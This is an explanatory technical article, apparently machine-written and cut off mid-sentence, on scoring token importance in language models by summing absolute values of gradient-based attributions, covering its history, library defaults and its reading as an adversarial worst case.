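# Scoring token importance by summing absolute values across embedding dimensions

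## From a vector per token to a single score

Summing absolute values across embedding dimensions is a way of scoring how much each token (a word or piece of a word) mattered to a language model's output. An explanation technique first produces a vector for each token, often with hundreds of entries. Adding up the absolute values of those entries gives the token's score, which is the L1 norm of the vector. Other ways to get a single score include adding the entries with their signs kept, taking the vector's Euclidean length, and taking its largest entry. These methods can rank the same tokens in different orders.

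### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers from which all later computation starts. The value of $d$ varies widely. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) used 60 numbers per word for a sentiment classifier and 1,000 for a model that reproduces its own input sentence. Below, $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $x_{ik}$ is its $k$-th entry.

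The output being explained must also be a single number. A sentiment classifier computes one score for "positive" and one for "negative", and a language model computes one for every candidate next token. We choose one of these scores to explain and call it $f$. If the input has $n$ tokens, each with a $d$-dimensional embedding, $f$ depends on $n \times d$ numbers.

The line $y = 3x + 2$ has slope 3, so raising $x$ by a little raises $y$ by three times as much. A curve has a slope at each point, namely that of the straight line that just touches it there. For a function of many numbers, one can hold all of them fixed except one and take the slope in that one, which is the partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_{ik}$. The $d$ slopes that belong to token $i$ form its gradient:

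$$g_i = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i1}}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{id}}\right)$$

A negative entry means that raising that number in the embedding would lower the score. Computing all of these slopes takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network, and Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the code takes one line.

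The result is a grid with a row for each token and a column for each dimension. Li and colleagues printed such grids as heatmaps of absolute values for sentences like "I hate the movie", where four words at 60 dimensions make 240 cells. The row for "hate" is visibly darker than the others, but the cells can't be interpreted one by one, because embedding dimensions have no meaning that a person could name. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, give this as their reason for pooling the numbers into one score per word.

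### From slopes to credit

A slope measures what would happen if an input changed. It leaves open how much that input contributed at its present value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the gap with a formula for the total capital that two investments yield after ten years:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

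The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro adds far more to the final capital in the second investment. But suppose an investor had put 1,000 euros into the first and 50 into the second (amounts chosen here for illustration). Multiplying each slope by the amount invested attributes 1,050 euros of the final capital to the first and 500 to the second, which reverses the order.

Gradient times input applies the same multiplication to every entry of an embedding:

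$$a_{ik} = x_{ik} \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

A neural network is not linear, so Li and colleagues approximate the class score near the given embedding with a linear formula, slope times embedding plus a constant. The numbers $a_{ik}$ are the separate terms of that formula. Each is a per-dimension attribution, which credits one entry of one embedding with part of the output.

The approximation can fail badly where the function has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, a function that equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives $2 \times 0 = 0$, although the output has climbed from 0 to 1 on the way. Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline $b$, a reference input that stands for absent information. It averages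 the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

$$a_{ik} = (x_{ik} - b_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ik}}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

The symbol $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so it averages one half. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full rise in the output. This equality illustrates completeness, the property that attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

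A program approximates the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that with a single point at the input and a baseline of zeros, the formula reduces to gradient times input.

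For text, the baseline may be a vector of zeros, an average embedding, or the embedding of a placeholder that marks a hidden or unknown word. The choice affects how much credit each input receives, and each result is correct for its own baseline. For example, Sarpong and Commey take $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, each factor receives half the credit. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, the second factor receives all of it.

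Both formulas assign a number to each coordinate of the input. This suits a table of patient data, where each coordinate has a name such as age or blood pressure. In a language model, the coordinates are the $n \times d$ embedding entries, but the unit with a name is the token, which is spread over $d$ of them, so either formula gives $d$ numbers per token. Images pose the same problem on a smaller scale, because each colour pixel has three values. Sundararajan and colleagues aggregated over the colour channels before drawing their pictures.

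### Sensitivity, credit and the token's own vector

Three different vectors with $d$ entries are now available for each token, and people apply the same collapsing rules to all of them. Suppose $d = 4$, and a sentiment model has the following numbers for the word "film":

| Vector for "film" | Entries | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −1, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Gradient | (3, 3, 1, −2) | 9 |
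| Gradient times input | (3, −3, 2, −2) | 10 |

The gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the score would change if the embedding changed slightly. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden triggers in language models, scores tokens by the length of the gradient vector. The per-dimension attribution measures how much each dimension contributes to the score. Bastings and Filippova insist on distinguishing sensitivity from contribution, because a model can be sensitive at some position in the text while the word there contributes little.

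A token's embedding, by contrast, does not depend on the chosen output, so it is the same vector for the positive score and the negative one. Some methods still use it to score tokens. *NormXLogit* (2024) takes the length of a token's input embedding as a sign of its importance. *VISTA* (2026) uses a published set of word vectors. It adds up the vectors of a prompt, subtracts one token's vector, and measures how far the total moves. Li and colleagues similarly scored words by their distance from the sentence's average embedding. Value vectors, which an attention layer copies from each token, also represent the token without reference to a chosen output score.

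Papers don't use consistent names for these vectors. Li and colleagues call the absolute value of the gradient "saliency". Bastings and Filippova use "saliency" to mean credit, as does *AdapLeR* (2022), which applies the word to gradient times input. "Gradient times input" is also ambiguous. Bastings and Filippova define it as the sum of the $d$ products, one number per token, whereas Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, treat it as a vector that still has to be reduced to a score. From here on it means the vector. Some work offers sensitivity and credit as interchangeable options. For example, *GBC* (2026), which concerns systems of cooperating AI agents, weights the connection between two agents' outputs by either the L1 norm of the gradient or the product of gradient and embedding.

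### Rules for collapsing a vector

Let $v = (v_1, \dots, v_d)$ be any of these vectors for one token. An aggregation is a rule that turns $v$ into one score. These are the common ones:

| Aggregation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Signed sum | $\sum_k v_k$ |
| Signed mean | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_k v_k$ |
| Absolute value of the signed sum | $\left\lvert \sum_k v_k \right\rvert$ |
| L1 norm | $\sum_k \lvert v_k \rvert$ |
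| Mean absolute value | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_k \lvert v_k \rvert$ |
| L2 norm | $\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}$ |
| Maximum norm | $\max_k \lvert v_k \rvert$ |

Two pairs of scores in the table differ only in scale. Every token has the same $d$, so dividing by it doesn't change the ranking. The signed mean and the signed sum therefore rank tokens identically, as do the mean absolute value and the L1 norm. Sushil and colleagues omit the square root from the L2 norm in their formula, which changes the spacing of the scores but not their order.

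The L1 norm takes the absolute value of each entry before summing, so positive and negative entries cannot cancel. They can cancel in the absolute value of the signed sum, which removes the sign only after the entries are added.

A paper that reports "the dot product of gradient and embedding" has used the signed sum of gradient times input, because a dot product multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds the products. The word "mean" can also refer to different calculations. Zaman and Belinkov compare averaging with the L2 norm across several methods, one of which returns the absolute value of each gradient entry. They observe that averaging is analogous to the L1 norm for that method. For gradient times input, averaging gives a signed mean, in which positive and negative entries cancel. In *GBC*, the "mean of L1 norm" is an average over tokens, taken after the norm has combined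 each token's dimensions into one score.

### Three words, five orders

Take the four-dimensional sentiment model again, with the score for "positive" as its output, and a review that contains the words "film", "good" and "dull". The numbers are invented, and small enough to check by hand. Gradient times input gives these attributions:

- "film": (3, −3, 2, −2)
- "good": (2, 1, 1, 1)
- "dull": (−4, 0, 0, 0)

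| Aggregation | film | good | dull | Order, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0 | 5 | −4 | good, film, dull |
| Signed mean | 0 | 1.25 | −1 | good, film, dull |
| Absolute value of the signed sum | 0 | 5 | 4 | good, dull, film |
| L1 norm | 10 | 5 | 4 | film, good, dull |
| Mean absolute value | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1 | film, good, dull |
| L2 norm | 5.10 | 2.65 | 4 | film, dull, good |
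| Maximum norm | 3 | 2 | 4 | dull, film, good |

Three words can be ranked in six ways, and the table contains five of those rankings. Each word ranks first under at least one rule and last under another.

The signed sum matches what most people would expect of a sentiment model, where "good" raises the score, "dull" lowers it, and "film" has no effect. *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for the Learning Interpretability Tool, which displays such scores, gives the usual reading of the sign. Removing a token with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in the class, and removing one with a negative score should raise it. Sorting by the signed sum therefore puts the strongest support first, irrelevant words in the middle, and the strongest opposition last. Sorting by its absolute value instead ranks words by influence regardless of direction, so "dull" moves ahead of "film".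 Sushil and colleagues do this to pick out a document's top words.

"Film" has a signed sum of zero because its four sizeable entries cancel, but its L1 norm is twice that of "good". "Good" has no negative entries, so its L1 norm equals its signed sum. "Dull" has only one nonzero entry, and it scores 4 under every rule that ignores signs and does not divide by $d$. The L2 and maximum norms give more weight to one large entry relative to several small ones than the L1 norm does. The L2 norm therefore ranks "dull" above "good", and the maximum norm, which uses only the largest entry, ranks "dull" first.

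Many tools then divide each score by the total over all tokens, so the reader sees shares. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) normalizes its L2 norms this way. The share for "film" would be 53% with the L1 norm, 43% with the L2 norm, 33% with the maximum norm and 0% with the absolute value of the signed sum.

Disagreements of this size also occur in real models. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a sentence from a film review in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score from the L2 norm of the gradient, the lowest from gradient times input with a signed sum, and a middling one from integrated gradients. These methods differ in both the vector and the aggregation, so the example does not isolate the effect of either. But a developer who suspects that the classifier associates particular people's names with a sentiment could find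 support in one method's scores and evidence against it in another's.

Researchers usually choose among such scores by their faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, as distinct from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers test faithfulness through proxies, whose results vary across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

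## How the sum of absolute values came into use

### From colour channels to embedding dimensions

The practice goes back to a method for photographs, which combined the numbers in a different way. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked the pixels of an image by their influence on a classifier's score for one class. They began with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

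$$S_c(I) = w_c^{\top} I + b_c$$

Here $I$ is the image written as a list of numbers, and the magnitude of each weight in $w_c$ shows how much the corresponding number in $I$ matters. For a deep network, they used the linear approximation that Li and colleagues later applied to embeddings, so the gradient entries take the place of the weights.

In a grey image each pixel is a single number, so the absolute value of its gradient entry can serve as its score. A colour pixel has three gradient entries, and Simonyan and colleagues used the largest of their absolute values as the score. If the entries for red, green and blue are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the pixel scores 0.5, whereas the sum of the absolute values, or L1 norm, would be 0.8. Their rule is the maximum norm, which the supplementary materials for *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes* call the "inf-norm".

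The aim was to locate the object, and the signs of the slopes were of little use for this. A negative slope means that brightening the pixel would lower the class score, but the pixel can still be part of the object. A black nose, for example, may help to identify a dog. Simonyan and colleagues used the pixels with the top 5% of importance scores as samples of the object's colours and those with the bottom 30% as samples of the background, then separated the two with a segmentation algorithm. In a 2013 competition for locating objects, this procedure had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. They had trained their network only on image labels, without marked object positions.

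Li and colleagues brought the idea to language, citing the work in computer vision as their inspiration. They noted that language differs from vision because its basic unit, the word, is a whole vector, but they still gave each dimension its own saliency score. In their heatmaps for the sentiment classifier, they didn't add up the absolute values, so readers had to judge by eye which word's row was darkest. Summing the absolute values in a row gives its L1 norm, which measures the row's overall darkness.

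Li and colleagues pooled the dimensions for their autoencoder, a model that reproduces its input sentence. Its heatmap shows how strongly each word the model produces depends on each word before it. Each pair of words has only one cell, so the cell shows an average over the 1,000 dimensions. When the model was about to produce "hate", for instance, the cells around "hate" in the input had high values. Li and colleagues call this quantity the "magnitude of average saliency value". They define saliency as an absolute value, so the quantity is probably a mean of absolute values, which is the L1 norm divided by 1,000. The phrase could also describe the absolute value of a signed average, but that fits their definition less well.

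### What later papers credit to them

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) attribute scoring by "the norm of the gradient" to both earlier papers, then use the L1 norm. They also apply it to the difference between two candidate tokens' scores. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) cites Simonyan and colleagues for the linear approximation and also uses the L1 norm of the gradient. Bastings and colleagues attribute "the mean absolute value or the $L_1$ norm" only to Li and colleagues.

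The last attribution is the most accurate, although it fits only the autoencoder heatmap. Simonyan and colleagues supplied the absolute value and the linear approximation, but they did not add anything up. The difference between their rule and the L1 norm also grows with the number of entries, because for any vector with $d$ entries

$$\max_k \lvert v_k \rvert \;\le\; \sum_k \lvert v_k \rvert \;\le\; d \cdot \max_k \lvert v_k \rvert$$

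The L1 norm of a colour pixel is at most three times its maximum norm, but for an embedding with 1,000 entries it can be up to 1,000 times as large. The success of the maximum norm on three colour channels is therefore weak evidence for summing over a thousand dimensions.

The linear approximation adds up the terms of gradient times input with their signs, so it does not lead to the L1 norm of the gradient either. That norm discards both the input values and the signs. It can be a reasonable measure of sensitivity, but it needs its own justification.

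The field also did not settle on one norm. Bastings and colleagues list two research groups that used the L2 norm of the gradient, in 2018 and 2019, and another that used the mean in 2021.

### How software makes the choice

Many researchers get their gradients from a library, whose default settings can determine whether the gradients keep their signs. One such library is Captum, a collection of explanation methods for models built with PyTorch, a common toolkit for neural networks. Its overview of attribution algorithms describes the Saliency method as returning the gradient, but according to the documentation of the Saliency class, the method returns absolute values unless the user sets the "abs" option to false.

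The output has the same shape as the input. The documentation's example is a batch of colour images, with three values per pixel. For text, the user gets $d$ nonnegative numbers per token and still has to choose how to aggregate them. The L2 and maximum norms ignore signs, so taking absolute values by default doesn't affect them. But it turns the sum into the L1 norm, and the mean into the L1 norm divided by $d$.

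In the invented sentiment model, for example, the gradient for the word "film" is (3, 3, 1, −2), with a signed mean of 1.25. Captum's default changes the entries to (3, 3, 1, 2), which raises the mean to 2.25. InputXGradient, Captum's class for gradient times input, keeps the signs and would return (3, −3, 2, −2) for the same word, with a mean of 0.

ferret, a Python library for explaining text models, contains both cases in a few lines of code. Its gradient explainer calls Captum and adds the result over the embedding dimensions. By default it calls InputXGradient, so the score is a signed sum. If the user switches off the multiplication by the input, ferret calls Saliency with its default settings, and the same addition produces the L1 norm. The score for "film" would go from 0 to 9. A user might expect this switch to remove only the embedding from the calculation, but it removes the signs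 as well. The label on the output changes from "Gradient (x Input)" to "Gradient", with no mention of absolute values.

Other tools build the aggregation into the method. The Learning Interpretability Tool offers the L2 norm of the gradient and the dot product of gradient and input as separate methods. Interpreto's *Saliency* has the same name as Captum's method but by default multiplies the gradient by the embedding. According to its documentation, it then reduces each token's vector to a single number, for example with a norm, but the documentation doesn't specify which norm.

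| Tool and method | Vector at default settings | Reduction to one score per token | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, Saliency | Absolute gradient | Left to the user | Removed |
| Captum, InputXGradient | Gradient times input | Left to the user | Kept |
| ferret, Gradient (x Input) | Gradient times input | Sum | Kept |
| ferret, Integrated Gradient | Integrated gradients | Sum | Kept |
| Interpreto, Saliency | Gradient times input | Unspecified, with a norm as the example | Depends on the reduction |
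| Learning Interpretability Tool, Grad L2 Norm | Gradient | L2 norm | Removed |
| Learning Interpretability Tool, Grad · Input | Gradient times input | Sum | Kept |

No method in the table has the L1 norm in its name. In Captum and ferret, the norm arises when a method removes the signs and the resulting values are then added or averaged.

### A hidden L1 norm in the literature

Zaman and Belinkov noticed this overlap between the mean and the L1 norm in their own comparison. It probably also affects an influential earlier study by Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020). *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* tested several gradient methods, each with two aggregations described as the "L2 norm and averaging". That description doesn't make clear whether the averages kept their signs, but the results contain a strong clue.

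One of the study's methods, guided backpropagation, changes only how gradients pass through the ReLU activation function. BERT, the Transformer in the study, uses a smoother function, GELU, instead. Guided backpropagation on BERT should therefore return the ordinary gradient, the same vector that Saliency starts from. The L2 scores are consistent with this. On a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the two methods scored 0.782 and 0.781 on a combined quality measure that runs from 0 to 1. With averaging, however, guided backpropagation fell to 0.468 while Saliency stayed at 0.772.

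If both averages had kept their signs, they should have been nearly equal too. Most likely, Saliency returned absolute values, as it does by default in Captum, while guided backpropagation kept the signs. The "mean" for Saliency would then be the L1 norm divided by $d$. This is an inference from the scores and could be checked against the study's public code.

The distinction matters because other researchers relied on the result. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) looked for tokens that a classifier wrongly treated as clues, such as punctuation marks in a detector of toxic tweets. They averaged each token's gradient and cited Atanasova and colleagues as evidence that averaging works. They also preferred averaging to the L2 norm because it gives "a sense of positively and negatively influential tokens", which requires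 a signed mean.

If the inference about Saliency is right, the mean that did well in the earlier study was taken over absolute values. The means of signed values, for gradient times input and guided backpropagation, had some of the worst results in that study. The citation would then be using the good results of an unsigned mean to support a signed one. Bastings and colleagues read the later paper as using the signed mean, and blame this choice for its low success rate in one test.

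### Why people use it

The most direct reason for taking absolute values is to keep positive and negative entries from cancelling, so a token like "film" no longer gets the same score as one that doesn't affect the model's output.

Nonnegative scores are also easier to display, because dividing each by their total gives shares between 0% and 100%. The signed sums for "film", "good" and "dull" add up to 1, so dividing by that total would give shares of 0%, 500% and −400%. A heatmap of unsigned scores needs only one colour. The Learning Interpretability Tool uses purple for unsigned scores and a scale from red to green for signed ones. A single colour doesn't show whether a token counts for or against the output, which Yin and Neubig give as one reason for excluding gradient norms from their study with human users.

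Gradient norms also take little compute, because they need only one backward pass and no baseline. Integrated gradients need a pass for every step along the path, and the Learning Interpretability Tool lets users choose between 5 and 100 steps. For the baseline, ferret replaces everything between the opening and closing markers with padding, the filler that makes short texts as long as others in a batch. Erasing tokens one at a time avoids gradients but, as Yin and Neubig point out, requires a separate run of the model for each erasure. The advantages of gradient norms come from using the plain gradient rather than from summing absolute values, since taking the L1 norm of integrated gradients still requires a baseline and a pass for every step.

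Pooling also spares readers a grid of dimensions that they cannot name. But the grid can show meaningful patterns that any single score per token hides. When Li and colleagues plotted the vectors that their sentiment model builds for phrases, a few dimensions grew stronger with intensifiers such as "a lot", and some reversed under negation, although less clearly.

These reasons apply equally to the L2 and maximum norms, which also prevent cancellation and produce nonnegative scores. The L1 norm differs from them because it adds up across tokens. If a tokenizer splits a word into three pieces, the L1 norm of all their entries together is the sum of the three separate scores. This does not generally hold for the other two norms. The property helps readers who want scores for whole words, but only if the software adds the pieces' scores. Interpreto reports one score per word by default and averages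 over the pieces, so under an L1 norm the three-piece word would receive a third of its total.

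## What the sum of absolute values measures

The L1 norm of a token's gradient measures how much the model's output could rise if each entry of the token's embedding shifted slightly in whichever direction raises the output. Whether this worst case matters depends on which shifts are possible.

### The largest change from small shifts

Suppose each embedding entry may shift by at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction, and let $\delta_k$ be the shift of entry $k$. If the slopes stay roughly constant over such short distances, the output changes by each slope times its shift, added up:

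$$\Delta f \approx \sum_k g_k \delta_k$$

Here $g_k$ is the $k$-th entry of the gradient. No term can exceed $\varepsilon \lvert g_k \rvert$, and a term reaches this value when its entry shifts by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the slope's sign. All entries can do this at once, because the limit on one doesn't depend on the others. The largest possible change is therefore

$$\max_{\lvert \delta_k \rvert \le \varepsilon} \sum_k g_k \delta_k = \varepsilon \sum_k \lvert g_k \rvert = \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$$

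In the invented sentiment model, the gradient for "film" is (3, 3, 1, −2). With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shift that increases the output most raises the first three entries by 0.1 and lowers the fourth by 0.1. The output rises by 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.9, which is 0.1 times the L1 norm of 9. The opposite shift lowers the output by the same amount.

This move is well known from research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted every pixel of an image by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its slope. This raised the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. They also pointed out that the effect grows with the number of entries, because many shifts that are each too small to notice can add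 up to a large change in the output.

Random shifts rarely line up like this. If each entry of "film" moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the effects tend to cancel. The change averages zero, and its typical size (the root mean square) is $\varepsilon$ times the L2 norm, or 0.48. With 1,000 slopes of equal size, the worst case is about 32 times the typical one. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, one network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training with random pixel shifts reduced this only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%.

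### Each norm has its own permitted moves

Limiting how far each entry can shift keeps the embedding within a box around its current position. Other limits lead to other norms. If the whole move can have a length of at most $\varepsilon$, the output changes most when the embedding moves along the gradient, and the change is $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's L2 norm. If the absolute shifts can add up to at most $\varepsilon$, the output changes most when only the entry with the steepest slope shifts, and the change is $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's maximum norm.

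| Limit on the move | Permitted region in two dimensions | Largest change | Best move for "film" at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Change for "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each entry shifts by at most $\varepsilon$ | Square | $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$ | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.9 |
| Length of the move is at most $\varepsilon$ | Disc | $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$ | (0.063, 0.063, 0.021, −0.042) | 0.48 |
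| Absolute shifts total at most $\varepsilon$ | Diamond | $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_\infty$ | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) or (0, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.3 |

Choosing a norm therefore means choosing a set of permitted moves. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) give the general rule in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. If the $p$-norm of the move is limited, the largest first-order change is proportional to the $q$-norm of the gradient, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. These two norms are called dual norms.

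The three results for "film" are not comparable, because the box contains more moves than the disc or the diamond. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct for this by loosening the other two limits until the typical shift per entry is the same. The three limits then permit equally large changes if a gradient's entries are all of similar size. So the norms can rank two tokens differently only if one token's gradient is concentrated in fewer entries than the other's.

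The limits also give a meaning to the percentages in a heatmap. If all tokens can move at once and each entry can move by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest total change is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of all the L1 norms, so a token's share of that sum is its share of the worst case. L2 shares can be read the same way if each token has its own length limit. If one length limit covers the whole text, each token's contribution to the largest change is proportional to its squared L2 norm, so shares based on unsquared norms no longer match.

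### Rescaling entries instead of shifting them

Gradient times input has a parallel meaning, with percentages in place of fixed shifts. Suppose each entry $x_k$ may grow or shrink by a fraction $s_k$ of its own value, with $\lvert s_k \rvert \le \varepsilon$. Its shift is then $s_k x_k$, and the output changes by

$$\Delta f \approx \sum_k s_k x_k g_k = \sum_k s_k a_k$$

where $a_k = x_k g_k$ is the entry's gradient times input. By the same argument as before, the largest change is $\varepsilon \sum_k \lvert a_k \rvert$. The L1 norm of gradient times input is thus the worst case when each entry is free to rescale independently.

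The embedding of "film" is (1, −1, 2, 1), and its gradient times input is (3, −3, 2, −2). If each entry can change by at most 10%, the worst case enlarges the first and third entries and shrinks the second and fourth, giving (1.1, −0.9, 2.2, 0.9). This raises the output by 1.0. The worst case raises it by 0.5 for "good" and 0.4 for "dull".

If every entry of the embedding must be scaled by the same factor, the effect on the output is proportional to the signed sum of the attributions. Enlarging every entry by 10%, for example, changes the output by 0 for "film", 0.5 for "good" and −0.4 for "dull". The L1 norm of the attributions applies instead when each entry can be scaled separately, and this is the only difference between the two measures.

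Numerical analysts have used such percentage limits since the 1980s to study how errors in data affect a computed result. Diao (2016), in *Mixed and componentwise condition numbers for a linear function of the solution*, derives the matching measure, which multiplies each absolute derivative by the absolute value of its entry and sums the products. In language processing, *Word Embedding Perturbation for Sentence Classification* (2018) describes a training method that multiplies each embedding entry by its own factor. The factors start at 1 and move in the direction that most increases the model's error. The slope of the error with respect to each factor is gradient times input. But the method fixes the length of the step, so the matching score would be the L2 norm.

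### Independent entries and a common scale

Both worst cases require the entries of an embedding to move independently, but changing a real word changes all its entries together, in a combination that the embedding table fixes. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) studied translation systems, one of which used 300 numbers per word and a vocabulary of 40,000 words. The worst-case move goes to a corner of a 300-dimensional box, which has $2^{300}$ corners, or about $10^{90}$, while a word in that system can change to only 39,999 others.

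The box also gives every entry the same limit. For images, Goodfellow and colleagues could justify this by the precision of the data. Digital images often store each pixel value in 8 bits, so a classifier's output should not change in response to shifts smaller than one step. Embedding dimensions have no such common step, and some may vary much more across the vocabulary than others.

Suppose the third dimension in the sentiment model varies ten times as much as the others. A fairer limit would then be 1 for that entry and 0.1 for the others, and the worst case for "film" would be 0.3 + 0.3 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.8. More than half of that comes from the third entry, which contributed least before. One remedy is to multiply each slope by the typical spread of its dimension before summing. Limiting each entry's change to a percentage of its value also adjusts for scale, but then an entry of zero can't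 move at all, even if other words have large values in that dimension. With either remedy, the sides of the box are still parallel to the embedding's axes, so the result depends on those axes.

### Moves as long as a word

The gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the embedding. On the flat part of the function that levels off at 1, every norm of the gradient is zero, even though moving the embedding back far enough would lower the output.

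Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that curvature can outweigh the slopes when the input changes by a finite amount. The slopes still predicted the damage well in their experiments, but those experiments used images, where a change can be too small to see. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because replacing a word moves its embedding all the way to another word's.

Several attacks on text models still use slopes to estimate the effect of a replacement, but add safeguards. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) calls the estimate "imperfect". Its attack uses the estimate to select 50 candidate tokens at each position, then runs the model on them to find the best one. One of the attacks by Michel and colleagues allows only a word's ten nearest neighbours as replacements, partly because slopes are more reliable over short distances.

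### Replacing one token with another

The formula for such a replacement shows how the L1 norm relates to actual edits. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced a method that finds harmful swaps of characters or words from the gradient. If token $a$ has embedding $e_a$ and its replacement $b$ has embedding $e_b$, the estimated change is

$$\Delta f \approx g \cdot (e_b - e_a) = \sum_k g_k (e_{bk} - e_{ak})$$

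Ebrahimi and colleagues write this with one-hot vectors, which have one entry per vocabulary token, set to 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all others. Michel and colleagues use the embedding form above, which gives the same number. One backward pass provides the gradients needed to score every possible swap.

The estimate keeps the signs of the slopes and of the embedding differences, so its terms can cancel. The L1 norm only sets an upper limit on it:

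$$\lvert g \cdot (e_b - e_a) \rvert \le \lVert g \rVert_1 \cdot \max_k \lvert e_{bk} - e_{ak} \rvert$$

Suppose the invented model has an embedding of (1.5, −1.5, 2, 1) for "movie" and (0.5, −1.5, 2, 1.5) for "flop". Each entry differs from the corresponding entry for "film" by at most 0.5, so the limit is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 for both words. Replacing "film" with "movie" has an estimated effect of 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, while replacing it with "flop" has an estimated effect of −1.5 − 1.5 − 1 = −4. The L1 norm of the gradient for "film" is 9 whichever word replaces it, so it does not reflect this difference.

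The same formula covers deleting a token if a neutral placeholder replaces it. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) scores tokens this way for a reward model, which rates a language model's answers during training. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between the token's embedding and that of an empty token, then adds the products, keeping their signs. If the empty token's embedding is all zeros, this is the signed sum of gradient times input. The signed sum therefore estimates the effect of a specific edit, while the L1 norm describes a change to the embedding that may not correspond to any edit.

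Ebrahimi and colleagues' results also show how few acceptable edits there can be. Their attack on a character-level news classifier succeeded on more than 90% of texts, even when success required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in its wrong answer. In one case, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed a story's predicted label from "World" to "Sci/Tech". But for a word-level sentiment classifier, they only allowed replacements with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. With one or two swaps, they found 41 successful attacks, or 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly. The strict rules account for much of this low number, so it doesn't measure how far the L1 norm overstates the effect of real edits. However, those rules define a harmless rewording, and the box is not restricted by them.

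In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) trained models on embeddings shifted to increase the error, and compared the direction of each shift with the directions of real words. In one sentence, a learner of English had written "practise" where "play" was correct. When the shift for "practise" could go in any direction, it came closest to the direction of a misspelt word, "UNFORTUNETELY". When Sato and colleagues only allowed combinations of directions towards existing words, it pointed to "play". They conclude that the unrestricted shifts "barely matched" the direction of any word, though they illustrate this with only two sentences. They also limited the length of the shift rather than the change in each entry. With a limit on each entry, the worst-case shift ends at a corner of a box, and there is no more reason to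 expect a word there.

### Large gradients on irrelevant words

In *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, Melamed and Caruana (2023) argue that words can have a large gradient norm even when they have little to do with the label. Real texts occupy only part of the space of possible embeddings, and the training data contain no information about directions that lead out of that part, so slopes in those directions may be large for reasons unrelated to the label.

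The argument builds on a proof by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They consider a network with two layers, of which only the first learns, and data confined to a flat subspace, like points on a sheet of paper in a room. Training never changes the first layer's weights in the directions that the data don't use, so these weights keep their random starting values. If $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions are unused and $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active, the part of the gradient in the unused directions very probably has a length of at least

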